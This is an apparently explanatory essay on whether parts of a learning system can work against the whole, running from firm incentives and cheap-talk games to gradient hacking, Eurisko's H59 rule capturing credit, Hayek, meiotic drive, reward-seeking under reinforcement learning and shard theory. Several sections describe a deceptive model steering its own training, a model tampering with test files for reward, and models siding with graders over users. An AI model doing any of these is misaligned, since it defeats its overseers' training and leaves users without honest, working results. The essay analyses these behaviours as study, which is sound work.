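Head office can also drop the rule of 5 each. If a division finds a project that would add 3 to the firm's total, it can spend 1 making the case for it. The total then rises from 10 to 12, and the division's half from 5 to 6. Making the same case without a real project would lower its half by 0.5. Head office can therefore believe a division that makes a case, and the spending that used to go to lobbying now gives head office useful information.

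Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, analyses how a firm could bring this about. He starts with units that each keep their own payoff and shows that it may pay a manager to send head office false information. One remedy is a salary plus a share of the whole organization's payoff:

wᵢ = αᵢw₀ + Aᵢ,

where *wᵢ* is manager *i*'s pay, *w₀* is the organization's payoff, *αᵢ* is a positive share and *Aᵢ* is a fixed salary. Whatever makes *w₀* as large as possible also makes *wᵢ* as large as possible. Head office only has to know the total, but for that reason the scheme cannot distinguish good decisions from bad ones. If one manager chooses badly, everybody's pay falls.

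Groves assumes that managers care only about their pay, so any positive share is enough. Real managers also care about their careers and the size of their departments. Suppose a division gives weight *v* to its own budget and weight 1 − *v* to its half of the total. If lobbying raises its own budget by 1 and lowers its half of the total by 0.5, the division gains *v* and loses 0.5(1 − *v*). It lobbies whenever *v* is above one-third.

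Profit sharing can therefore fail in a firm if the private stakes are large enough. For a component trained on a single loss, the private stake *v* appears to be zero, though it may not be in networks with several losses. Gradient descent also avoids the weakness Groves identified, because it calculates a separate slope for each parameter instead of giving them all the same bonus or penalty.

### Advice between parties with the same goal

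Shared interests also make honest advice possible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. If their preferences differ, the message in equilibrium (when neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour alone) reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

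For example, suppose a division's need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Head office wants to give it exactly what it needs, the division wants 0.1 more than that, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred amount. If head office believed any exact figure the division reported, the division would always report 0.1 more than it needed.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the ranges for this kind of problem. Each must be longer than the one below it by four times the sender's bias, or 0.4 here. Two ranges fit, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. Three would not, because even if the shortest had no length, the other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1.

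Head office gives 0.15 when the division reports the lower range and 0.65 when it reports the upper range. A division that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Divisions that need less prefer to report the lower range, and those that need more prefer the upper one. These vague reports are credible, but head office still knows much less than the division.

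As the bias shrinks, the division can report its need in more and narrower ranges. With no bias, the division can report its exact need and head office can act on it, since neither would gain by doing anything else. A component whose only effect on training comes through the shared loss is like this unbiased division.

But common interests do not guarantee communication. Wolitzky points out that there is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make any of them informative, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring uninformative messages.

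Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, give reasons to expect informative communication instead. They consider players with monotonic strategies, in which higher messages go with higher values. Under a standard technical condition, such players end up at a single informative equilibrium if they repeatedly choose their best responses to each other.

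Something like babbling can occur in a network. Suppose a component's output and the strength of the connection that carries it are both zero. Changing either number alone has no effect on the network's output, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent changes neither number. Starting from random parameters makes this exact deadlock unlikely. If it did occur, the network would lose a useful signal, but no component would benefit.

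### Five properties of gradient descent

Team theory assumes that members pursue the shared payoff. Parameters do not pursue anything, so anyone making the machine-learning argument has to show that training itself counteracts any component that raises the loss.

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the London AI company Conjecture, makes this argument in detail. It identifies five properties of gradient descent that a gradient-hacking subnetwork would have to overcome.

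1. Gradient descent updates everything at once. A subnetwork connected to the output in the ordinary way cannot shield itself, because the updates reach its internal workings, its inputs and the connections that carry its signals onward.
2. It moves in the direction of steepest descent. An improvement elsewhere does not excuse a part that raises the loss, so subnetworks cannot trade one against the other.
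3. It keeps no record of the past. Each update depends only on the current slopes. A subnetwork cannot bargain by raising the loss now in return for lowering it later, and its past good work earns it no protection.
4. It uses only slopes. It does not calculate how a change in one parameter would alter the effect of changing another. A subnetwork therefore gains nothing by arranging for damage to follow if training interferes with it.
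5. It calculates each slope for an infinitely small change, however large the actual step turns out to be. A sudden jump in the loss a short distance away does not affect the calculation, so it cannot serve as a threat either.

Unlike a genetic algorithm, gradient descent does not trade damage in one subnetwork for improvement in another. A genetic algorithm makes random variants of a network and keeps those that perform best. Suppose a variant improves one subnetwork, lowering the loss by 3, and worsens another, raising the loss by 1. The loss falls by 2 overall, so the genetic algorithm may keep both changes. Gradient descent uses a separate slope for each subnetwork, so it moves toward the improvement without the damage.

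Conjecture expects gradient hackers to appear much more readily under genetic algorithms, because these keep or discard whole candidates, good and bad features together. Natural selection does the same with animals, so the argument is much less reassuring about an evolved brain than about a network trained by gradient descent.

### A saboteur in a toy network

A network with three numbers is enough to show the mechanism. Its output is

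h + g·s,

where *h* is the contribution of the part that does the job properly, *s* is the contribution of a "saboteur" and *g* is the strength of the connection between the saboteur and the output. The correct output is 1. At the start *h* = 1, *s* = −0.5 and *g* = 1, so the saboteur pulls the output down to 0.5. The loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − 0.5)² = 0.125.

For now, *h* stays fixed. The slope of the loss is −(1 − output) × *s* for *g*, and −(1 − output) × *g* for *s*. These come to

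slope for g = −0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25,

slope for s = −0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

With a learning rate (step size) of 0.4, one step of gradient descent gives:

g = 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9,

s = −0.5 − 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.3.

The output is now 1 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = 0.73, and the loss has fallen to about 0.036. The step has weakened both the saboteur and its connection, and further steps continue the process.

| Step | g | s | Output | Loss |
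|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| **1** | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.73 | 0.036 |
| **2** | 0.868 | −0.203 | 0.824 | 0.015 |
| **3** | 0.853 | −0.142 | 0.879 | 0.007 |

Eventually *s* reaches zero while *g* settles at about 0.84. The connection remains but no longer carries anything harmful. If *s* had been frozen at −0.5, training would have reduced *g* to zero and cut the saboteur off. In this example, the saboteur would survive only if both numbers were protected from training.

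A threat would not help the saboteur either. Suppose a second circuit subtracts 1 from the output when *s* is above −0.4 and otherwise does nothing. A manager who knew about this might leave the saboteur alone. But gradient descent calculates its slopes at *s* = −0.5, where the second circuit is inactive, so it takes the same step as before. The output drops to −0.27 and the loss jumps to 0.81.

The circuit now contributes to the error, so the loss has a slope with respect to the circuit's strength as well. With the same learning rate, the next step reduces that strength from 1 to about 0.49 and lowers the loss to 0.07, below its level before the threat was triggered. The threat cannot work as a deterrent because the centre cannot predict the damage.

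*Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes a related difficulty for a subnetwork that penalises the rest of the network for failing to meet the subnetwork's objective. The subnetwork would have to block updates both to that objective and to the mechanism that delivers the penalty. Otherwise the objective drifts toward something easier to satisfy, and eventually becomes a constant that any behaviour satisfies.

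### When another part makes up for the saboteur

Holding *h* fixed made the toy network unusually hard on the saboteur. In an ordinary network, training would adjust *h* too. The slope for *h* is −0.5 at the start, so the first step raises *h* from 1 to 1.2. Together with the changes in *g* and *s*, this brings the output to 0.93 and the loss to about 0.002.

After a few more steps, the error and all the slopes are practically zero. But *h* has settled at about 1.24, and the saboteur is still subtracting about 0.24. It keeps nearly half its original effect on the output because another part compensates for it. Conjecture includes such adjustments among the ways gradient descent reduces a bad subnetwork's influence. They lower the loss, but they can also remove the pressure to eliminate the subnetwork.

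More varied training examples would usually prevent this. Suppose the saboteur is active on half the examples and inactive on the rest, and the correct output is always 1. An *h* of 1.24 would then be too high whenever the saboteur was inactive. Both kinds of example come out right only if *h* returns to 1 and *g·s* goes to zero.

Variety helps, though, only if the saboteur affects some of the examples. A circuit that is inactive on every training example has no effect on the loss, so its slopes are zero and gradient descent does not change it. Training would not have helped such a circuit form, but it would not remove one that already existed. This gap exists even in ideal gradient descent, without practical shortcuts such as capping very large updates.

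Conjecture's conclusion is narrower than its essay's title suggests. Conjecture considers a gradient hacker "probably impossible", at least for any appreciable length of time, when a network learns by ideal gradient descent from a fixed supply of independent examples. The conclusion does not carry over to reinforcement learning, because there the network's behavior can affect what it learns from later.

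The essay also draws on its writer's failed attempts to build toy gradient hackers by hand, which it acknowledges may reflect a lack of creativity. These failures are weak evidence because training can find arrangements nobody would think to design. The mathematics is much stronger evidence, but it concerns components that raise the loss on training examples.

### Having no motive, no advantage and no harmful effect

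The phrase "shared interests" can mislead when applied to a network. A ship's lookout and helmsman share an interest because both want to reach the shore, but a parameter does not want a low loss. The loss determines how training changes the parameter, and the parameter receives nothing when the loss falls.

This supports the view, because a component with no payoff of its own cannot have a conflicting one during training. But after training, the component may still represent something quite different from the loss, because gradient descent favours whatever internal mechanisms lower the loss.

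Suppose a network is trained only to win at chess. One component estimates the danger to the network's king and favors defensive moves, while another looks for attacks. The balance between them works well in the training games. The programmers then stop training the network and enter it in a chess variant where fast attacks are much more valuable. The defensive component now has too much influence on the choice of move, and no further training corrects it.

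The component may have no conception of its own advantage, and it gains nothing when its influence decides a move, but the network still loses games because of the component. There are therefore three separate questions: whether a component has a motive, whether it gains by influencing the centre, and whether it does harm.

To show that a component does not pursue its own advantage, a researcher would have to examine what it computes. Knowing the loss is not enough, because a network trained to predict or to win might contain parts that represent goals.

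A component gains a selective advantage from influence only if its effect on the centre helps it persist or grow by more than its contribution to lowering the loss would explain. That contribution has to be excluded because gradient descent strengthens useful components anyway. Evidence for or against such an advantage has to come from how training updates the component.

A component does no harm if the whole system would do no better without it or with a different version of it. Measuring this requires testing the whole system, including in situations that training did not cover.

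| Case | Motive | Advantage from influence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saboteur with *h* fixed** | No | No, updates weaken it | Yes, until it reaches zero |
| **Saboteur offset by *h*** | No | No, but updates stop weakening it | None on the training example, possible elsewhere |
| **Defensive chess component in the new variant** | Not needed | No, updates have stopped | Yes |
| **Lobbying division in a firm** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

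Team theory describes agents with no private interests, so it addresses whether a component has a motive to lobby. The properties of gradient descent determine whether a component could gain by working against the loss. Neither argument rules out harm from a component that behaves badly in new conditions.

*Gradient hacking* describes a deceptive model that might steer its own training to produce a successor without any detectable deceptive thinking. The successor could keep behaving in the same harmful way because the behaviour was hard-coded, or because it was pursuing a poor stand-in for the intended goal. A researcher who searched the successor for an intention to deceive might find none, even though its behaviour would be just as harmful.

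## The view that self-favouring parts spread without wanting anything

A component can do harm without intending to, and some researchers hold that it can also gain influence at the expense of the whole in the same way. If something it does happens to raise the score the centre uses to decide what to keep, the component will spread, whether or not the effect is good for the whole. On this view, lobbying requires only a score that the parts can affect and a process that keeps whatever scores well.

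### A rule that put its name on other rules' work

The classic example comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford to make discoveries by itself. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying to generalize any operation that has often been useful. Eurisko applied them to number theory, chip design and a naval wargame, winning the game's US national tournament in 1981 and 1982. It stored its heuristics in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so one heuristic could inspect, alter or create another.

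Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that items in the program carried a number called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, for how useful they had proved. The Worth of the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame, fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried it kept losing simulated battles. Very general problem-solving methods had low Worth because they had rarely produced anything useful. When other things were equal, Eurisko ran the heuristics with higher Worth.

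One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote for itself, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999. At first nobody could see why. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program recorded a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This is a very simple form of reward-channel capture. H59 was a rule for editing a list, and it did not need to represent or pursue its own success. Eurisko produced many variations on its heuristics, and one of them happened to act on the records the program used to calculate Worth.

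During an experiment that Lenat calls ill-advised, another faulty heuristic arose in Eurisko, according to which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and the program should eliminate them. It was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first. H59 was also bad for the program but rose to the top, whereas this heuristic damaged its own position and disappeared without help.

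Ordinary safeguards could not stop tricks like H59's, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. In a firm, a rule of this kind usually blocks some useful changes too. Eurisko probably lost little, because its changes to its own control code had always produced bugs.

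H59 shows that reward-channel capture can happen without a motive, but Lenat describes the case in only a paragraph and does not measure how many discoveries the program lost as a result. He also did some of the selecting himself. During the wargame runs, he went through the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked.

### Payment for being active at the right moment

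Eurisko's heuristics could write to their own records. John Holland of the University of Michigan designed a scheme in which a rule has to earn its score from other rules.

Holland, in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes systems of many simple rules that communicate by posting messages. A rule acts when certain messages are present, and it then posts a message of its own. Each rule has a strength, which serves as an estimate of its usefulness. When the messages present satisfy several rules, each makes a bid and only the highest bidders act. The bid is

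b = c × r × s,

where *s* is the rule's strength, *r* measures how specific its conditions are and *c* is a constant such as 1/8.

A rule that acts gives the strength it bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. It regains strength if its own message triggers further rules, because they give their bids to it. When a reward arrives from outside, all the rules active at that moment share it equally. Over many repetitions, strength passes back from the rules that received the reward to the earlier rules that led to them. The scheme doesn't need a record of long sequences of events.

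It also gives some protection against freeloaders. Suppose one rule opens a door and posts the message "door open", and a second rule then walks through and collects a reward. A third rule freeloads by posting the same message without opening the door. The second rule requires both the message and an open door, so it does not act. The freeloader loses its bid, and after enough losses it is too weak to compete.

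Holland leaves aside what happens when the rule that opens the door and the freeloader are active together. The door is then open, so the walking rule acts, and the credit it passes back is split equally between the two, even though the freeloader did nothing.

Sharing rewards equally creates a bigger problem. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the reward smaller. Suppose three rules are active when a reward of 60 arrives, so each gets 20. If each rule bids a tenth of its strength and has no other income, its strength settles at 200, where its bid of 20 equals its income.

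Then a fourth rule appears that is always active at that moment, and its action spoils part of the result, so the reward drops to 40. Each of the four rules now gets 10 and settles at a strength of 100, so the new rule ends up as strong as the three that produced the reward. Those three now bid 10 instead of 20, so the earlier rules that prepared the way for them also receive less.

Equal sharing was meant to help credit reach the early steps of a plan sooner. In Holland's example, a general "going home" rule stays active from the start of the journey to the end. It receives part of the final reward, and the next time it can pass credit to the rule that began the journey. Without such a rule, credit moves back only one step per repetition, so a 20-step plan needs about 20 repetitions before its first step receives any. But a rule that stays active for no good reason receives the same share.

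### An economy with owners

Baum and Durdanovic blamed such failures on missing property rights and built an artificial economy called Hayek to test the idea.

Hayek consists of small programs, called agents, each with some wealth. It holds a series of auctions for the right to act on the world. In each auction, every agent simulates its program's actions, estimates the value of the resulting situation, and bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward from the world plus the next winner's bid.

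Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. Agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear. A very small tax on computing favours quick programs.

Suppose three agents act in turn, bidding 20, 50 and 90, and the last one earns a reward of 100.

| | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| **Agent 2** | 50 | 90 | 40 |
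| **Agent 3** | 90 | 100 | 10 |

The payments between agents cancel out. Together the agents earn 80, which is the reward minus the opening bid.

An idle agent would lose money if it bought the world from Agent 2, did nothing, and sold it to Agent 3 for 90. Agent 3 is already bidding 90 in the same auction, so the idle agent would have to pay more than 90 to win.

Baum and Durdanovic rely on three principles: everything has an owner, no agent has to sell, and trades neither create nor destroy money. An owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If the agents also accept only profitable deals, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. The agents start as random code and are far from rational, but those that make bad deals go broke.

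### What happened when the rules changed

The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The program must copy the leftmost stack by moving one block at a time among the other three, then signal that it has finished. It gets no reward for partial progress, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the height of the leftmost stack.

In its best run, Hayek solved almost 90 percent of problems with templates 200 blocks high and nearly all of those with templates 100 blocks high. More than 1,000 agents divided the work. A few removed wrong blocks from the copy, about 1,000 added blocks, and some declared the job finished. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on a single large problem.

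These runs included a function, NumCorrect, that counted the correct blocks at the bottom of the copy. Without it, Hayek evolved an approximation of the function and solved problems about 50 blocks high. A neural network trained by a standard reinforcement learning method managed four blocks without the function and eight with it. The network's version of the task was easier because the experimenters declared when the job was finished.

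Baum and Durdanovic then changed the rules of the economy.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| **Intact, with NumCorrect** | Almost 90% of 200-block problems in the best run |
| **Intact, without NumCorrect** | Problems of about 50 blocks |
| **Winner drawn with probability proportional to its bid** | Never more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect |
| **Agents able to create money** | Agents exploit the leak and cooperation disappears |
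| **Money drains out too fast** | Collapse to essentially random agents |

Drawing the winner by chance could do damage by letting the idle agent profit without improving anything. If it bids 10 against Agent 3's 90, it wins one auction in ten. When it wins, it buys the world for 10 and can sell it to Agent 3 for 90, making a profit of 80. Agent 2, which did the work, receives 10 instead of 90 and can do nothing to prevent the sale.

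But drawing winners by chance in this control both weakens property rights and produces worse decisions, even if no agent takes advantage of it. When hundreds of agents make similar bids, the best one will seldom win, and a long sequence of such choices could easily fail for that reason alone. The six-block limit is therefore good evidence that Hayek needs its auction rule, but weaker evidence that freeloading caused the collapse.

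The runs with created money are closer to H59. In some of them, new agents arrived with money from outside the economy, and more than once bugs in the code let in money in other ways. The agents that spread were those that collected the new money, and the agents stopped cooperating on the puzzles. No agent had to understand that there was a bug. Baum and Durdanovic describe this outcome but give no figures, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

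Strict ownership also has drawbacks. Only one agent can act at a time. The economy is also stable only if each agent usually sells to a higher bidder, which rules out many working programs that a person could write. Partly for this reason, an early version of Hayek could solve large Blocks World problems only with rewards for partial progress. Economists would count such losses in a firm as influence costs.

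### Genes that share a body

Living things supply cases that nobody programmed. Most animals and plants carry two versions of each gene, and a type of cell division called meiosis puts one of them, at random, in each egg or sperm. When meiosis works fairly, each version gets into half of the eggs or sperm, so it can spread by natural selection only by making its carriers more successful.

Some versions of a gene raise their own odds of being inherited, which biologists call meiotic drive. In mice, a group of genes called the t haplotype acts like a poison on sperm that lack it, while sperm that carry it are immune. In maize, structures called knobs attach early to the machinery that separates the chromosomes, so they end up in the egg more than half the time.

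A driving gene can spread even if it seriously harms its carriers. Suppose a rare version gets into 80 percent of its carriers' eggs and sperm instead of 50 percent. It becomes more common as long as its carriers have more than 62.5 percent as many offspring as other animals, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Such a gene would still spread if it reduced its carriers' offspring by a third.

This bears directly on whether parts with a shared fate can come into conflict. The genes in a body share its fate for as long as it lives, but one gene can still do better than the others when they are passed on to offspring. The evidence is also much stronger than a single story about a program, because biologists have found drive in many species.

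Bodies have a partial defence in recombination, which swaps stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes during meiosis and so breaks up groups of genes. A gene for a poison and a gene for its antidote spread well together, but a sperm that inherits only the poison gene dies like any other sperm without the antidote. The t haplotype avoids this because part of its chromosome is inverted, which keeps its genes together. Recombination resembles the Chinese experiment in which civil servants did not know which boss would evaluate them. A gene whose partners keep changing gains little from an arrangement that works with only one of them.

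Some writers on gradient hacking use meiotic drive as a model for a hacker that does no planning. They compare the driving gene to a circuit that persists only because its structure makes it hard for training to change, and they contrast this circuit with a network that has goals and works out how to steer its training. Gradient descent has nothing like recombination, so circuits that protected one another would stay together. But it also has no random draw between rival circuits, so a circuit has nothing to bias the way a driving gene does.

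### Demons in imperfect search

Wentworth (2020), in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, looks for what such cases have in common. A process searches for an improvement, such as a fitter organism or a more profitable firm, but the search is imperfect, usually because it tries only small changes or judges them by incomplete information. Some pattern happens to affect which changes the search tries or accepts, in a way that keeps the pattern going. If variants of the pattern then compete, those that steer the search more effectively win. Wentworth calls the results demons, though most of them have no mind.

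One of the essay's examples is a gene that makes its carriers produce mostly males, which can spread until the species dies out. A reader objected that such a gene should stop spreading because the rarer sex has more offspring on average. But the gene may be on the Y chromosome, which only males carry. It then loses nothing when its carrier has no daughters, and it keeps spreading as females become scarce.

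Managers are another example. A firm searches for profit partly by letting managers choose projects, and managers favour projects that make them look good. Some of those projects change how the firm evaluates managers, which makes it easier for them to look good next time. Managers have motives, but Wentworth claims that the same feedback can occur without motives.

Another reader asked how a demon differs from a local minimum, a dead end where every small change makes things worse. The reply was that a demon arises from competition among patterns, whereas a search may fall into the first local minimum it meets. By that standard, H59 may not be a demon. The reader thought Eurisko would probably have stayed stuck with the same trick forever, with nothing more effective replacing it.

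The essay gives no way to predict when demons will appear. *Tessellating Hills* (2020), a follow-up by another writer, tried to produce one in a simple setting. It applies gradient descent, with a little random noise, to a function of 17 variables. The main way to lower the loss is to increase one variable, x₀. Each of the other 16 controls a bumpy pattern that gets stronger as the search moves further in that variable's direction.

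If a pattern happens to push the search in a direction that strengthens the pattern, it then pushes harder, which strengthens it further. Suppose two patterns start equally strong, and every 100 steps one grows by 10 percent and the other by 20 percent. After 2,000 steps, they are about 6.7 and 38 times as strong as at the start. The stronger pattern now largely determines where the search goes, although no step involved comparing the two.

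In the reported run, x₀ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other variables wandered. Then a combination of patterns reinforced itself and grew rapidly. By about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley, and x₀ stopped rising.

Readers reproduced the effect with a single pattern, which raised doubt about whether selection played any part in it. One suggested that the search gets caught on the first ridge that slants the wrong way. The writer agreed that the model was "pretty contrived" and that it could not show how common demons are. The feedback was also built in, because the function made each pattern stronger in a particular direction.

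Even if selection does occur in this model, it does not overturn the argument that gradient descent works against anything that raises the loss. Apart from the noise, the search always moves downhill, and the pattern prevails because following it lowers the loss locally. But the search ends somewhere much worse than it could have reached. The winning pattern is also a feature of the landscape of possible networks, not a circuit inside one of them.

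### Traits that spread through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answer that a grader scores highly, so the model's answers behave rather like a population whose members reproduce at different rates.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the comparison exact. They define a trait as anything that one can score in a model's answers, such as flattery. The trait level *T* is the average score, weighted by how likely each answer is. For each answer, *ω* is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score *s* of a given answer stays fixed, the change in the trait level is

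ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, two right and two wrong. Both right answers and one of the wrong ones agree with the user's guess, so the level of agreement is 0.75. Training raises the probability of each right answer from 0.25 to 0.3 and lowers that of each wrong one to 0.2. The level of agreement rises to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. The covariance gives the same increase of 0.05, although the grader did not score agreement.

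Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied across runs from 10 to 90 percent. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the final test.

The equation tracked the change closely, but this does not show that it can forecast which traits will spread, because it is true by definition and calculating *ω* requires the model from after the training step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to prediction, using how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gives it to estimate how that behaviour will change. A related formula for the reward itself, fitted on a single run, predicted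 gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

Following hints is also a milder case than H59, which spread by interfering with the records. Hint-following spread because it helped the model find correct answers in training, and it became harmful when the hints were bad. A closer match to H59 would be a trait of aiming at the grader's approval itself.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to suggest when that trait might win out. In it, an AI can do well on a task either by learning skills specific to that task or by reasoning about what will earn reward. A task-specific skill gets practice only on its own task, while reasoning about reward may get practice on every task. If 10,000 training problems are spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, each specific skill is practised on 200 problems and reasoning about reward on up to 10,000. More varied training therefore favours reward-seeking,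 if reward-seeking carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do and gives some advantage on average.

This is only a hypothesis, and *Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, such as treating every answer as either reward-seeking or not. Other traits can also be useful across many tasks. Much of the same reasoning could apply to an AI that seeks power because power helps with many of its training tasks, and a reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks too.

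There is some direct evidence that reward-seeking grows during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. They then gave the copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing the work.

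| | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Later version** | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended much more than the earlier version's on what it had learned about the grader. The comparison is imperfect because both sets of documents made the earlier version much more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to promises. But across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other.

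Selection seems to have produced something like a motive in this work. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Nothing in H59 had to do this. A process without goals can therefore favour a system that has them. However, these findings all concern traits of whole models, and none shows one component of a network gaining at the expense of another.

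### What a network would need

Most of the systems in which parts clearly gained at one another's expense were not trained by gradient descent. Eurisko kept a Worth for each heuristic, Holland's scheme kept a strength for each rule, and Hayek kept a sum of money for each agent. A part could increase its total without doing better work, just as a gene can leave more copies of itself without helping the organism. Gradient descent keeps no such total for each component. A circuit that only labelled other circuits' work as its own would not change the network's output, so training would not strengthen it.

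Reinforcement learning can produce something that looks similar. If a model learns to alter the file that tests its code, its reward goes up, and training strengthens the circuits that did the tampering. But the reward is for the whole answer, so training can also strengthen the circuits that wrote the code, and the harm falls on the people who wanted working code. For one circuit to get ahead of the others as H59 did, the network would also need an internal score that affects which parts it uses or trains, such as the one a router uses to choose among experts.

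## The view that learned values compete for control of behaviour

A part of a mind might also gain strength relative to its rivals without any internal score. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions affect what happens to it next, and so which rewards it receives. A part that often controls behaviour gets more chances to earn reward, and reward makes it stronger. Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, explains human values by such a process. Its supporters expect something similar in artificial networks that learn from rewards.

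### How reward builds a shard

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, so similar thoughts become more likely in similar situations. After enough of these episodes, the person has a friendship shard.

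In this account, reward strengthens whatever led to it but need not become a goal. The person ends up caring about the friend and may never think about reward.

Several shards are often active together, and each bids for or against the plans under consideration. Bidding just means making the mind more or less likely to adopt a plan, so even a simple habit can do it. The theory has no standard formula for bids, but an invented one shows how they might work.

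Suppose a man has a fitness shard of strength 5 and a friendship shard of strength 6. Each shard's bid is its strength times its activation, which ranges from 0 to 1. The running shoes by his door activate the fitness shard at 0.8, for a bid of 4. If he hasn't heard from his friends that evening, the friendship shard's activation is only 0.2 and its bid is 1.2, so he goes for a run. If a friend phones, the friendship shard's activation rises to 0.9 and its bid to 5.4, which is higher than the fitness shard's 4, so he goes to the pub.

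If every good evening at the pub adds 0.5 to the friendship shard's strength, five of them raise it to 8.5. A photograph of his friends, which activates the shard at 0.5, used to produce a bid of 3 and leave him running. It now produces a bid of 4.25, enough to send him to the pub. The friendship shard has grown because it controlled his evenings. Unlike Eurisko's H59, it did not alter any record, and the man may well be happier.

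### Avoiding experiences that would change the balance

Rewards can change which shards prevail in everyday life, and shard theorists call a large change value drift. A mind that can foresee the drift may avoid it. A father who has never gambled might refuse an invitation to a casino because he can picture himself hooked and his children neglected. The shard concerned with his children bids against going for the same reason it would bid against leaving them alone overnight. The refusal also keeps that shard strong, whether or not it values its own strength, because he avoids an experience that would have strengthened a competing shard.

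The father gives up an evening out by refusing, but he may benefit a great deal, so there is no influence cost here. A fear of flying is more worrying. It keeps a person off planes, so he never has the uneventful flights that would weaken it. The fear persists partly because of its effect on his decisions, and he is worse off as a result. This doesn't require the fear to forecast anything or have an interest in its own survival.

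Shard theory also offers an account of rationalization. An ex-smoker at a party might go outside with the smokers. Whatever made him quit would oppose the plan "have a cigarette", but not the plan "get some fresh air". Once outside, he smokes, and the reward strengthens the old habit. On this account, the smoking shard promoted a plan that led to a cigarette while hiding its purpose from the other shards.

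An obvious objection is that shards share a single picture of the world. If the smoking shard can use it to predict that fresh air will lead to a cigarette, so can the shard that opposes smoking. Proponents say they are unsure how the opposing shard would miss this. Perhaps some planning is unconscious, so a prediction one shard uses is not available to all the others.

Another explanation requires no hidden plan. Getting some air, joining a conversation and standing near the smell of tobacco each seem harmless, so none meets much opposition, and together they put him beside an open packet. The smoking shard may contribute only a pang of longing, while the mind's ordinary ability to make up reasons supplies a justification for each step.

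### A coalition of goals

Some writers think shards could be much more sophisticated than habits. According to the reference page *shard theory*, shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough for researchers to model them as negotiating with each other, which might explain why people act against their own better judgment.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo develops a similar idea in *Coalitional agency*, starting from a conflict between keeping goals and revising them. An agent has good reason to protect its goals, because once they change it will not want to change them back. But it cannot always keep them unchanged. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main aim is to get his soul into heaven. If he becomes clever enough to realize that souls and heaven do not exist, he has to drop the goal or find a reasonable replacement, such as avoiding torture while he is alive.

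Ngo assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect themselves. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal has to bargain with the others. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but do not dominate the agent's behaviour.

Under these assumptions, a goal that gains influence early can keep it after much cleverer goals appear. Suppose two goals initially agree to each control half of the agent's resources, and one later becomes ten times better at planning. If the agreement holds, the other still controls its half. Ngo compares this to how his childhood goals still affect what he does.

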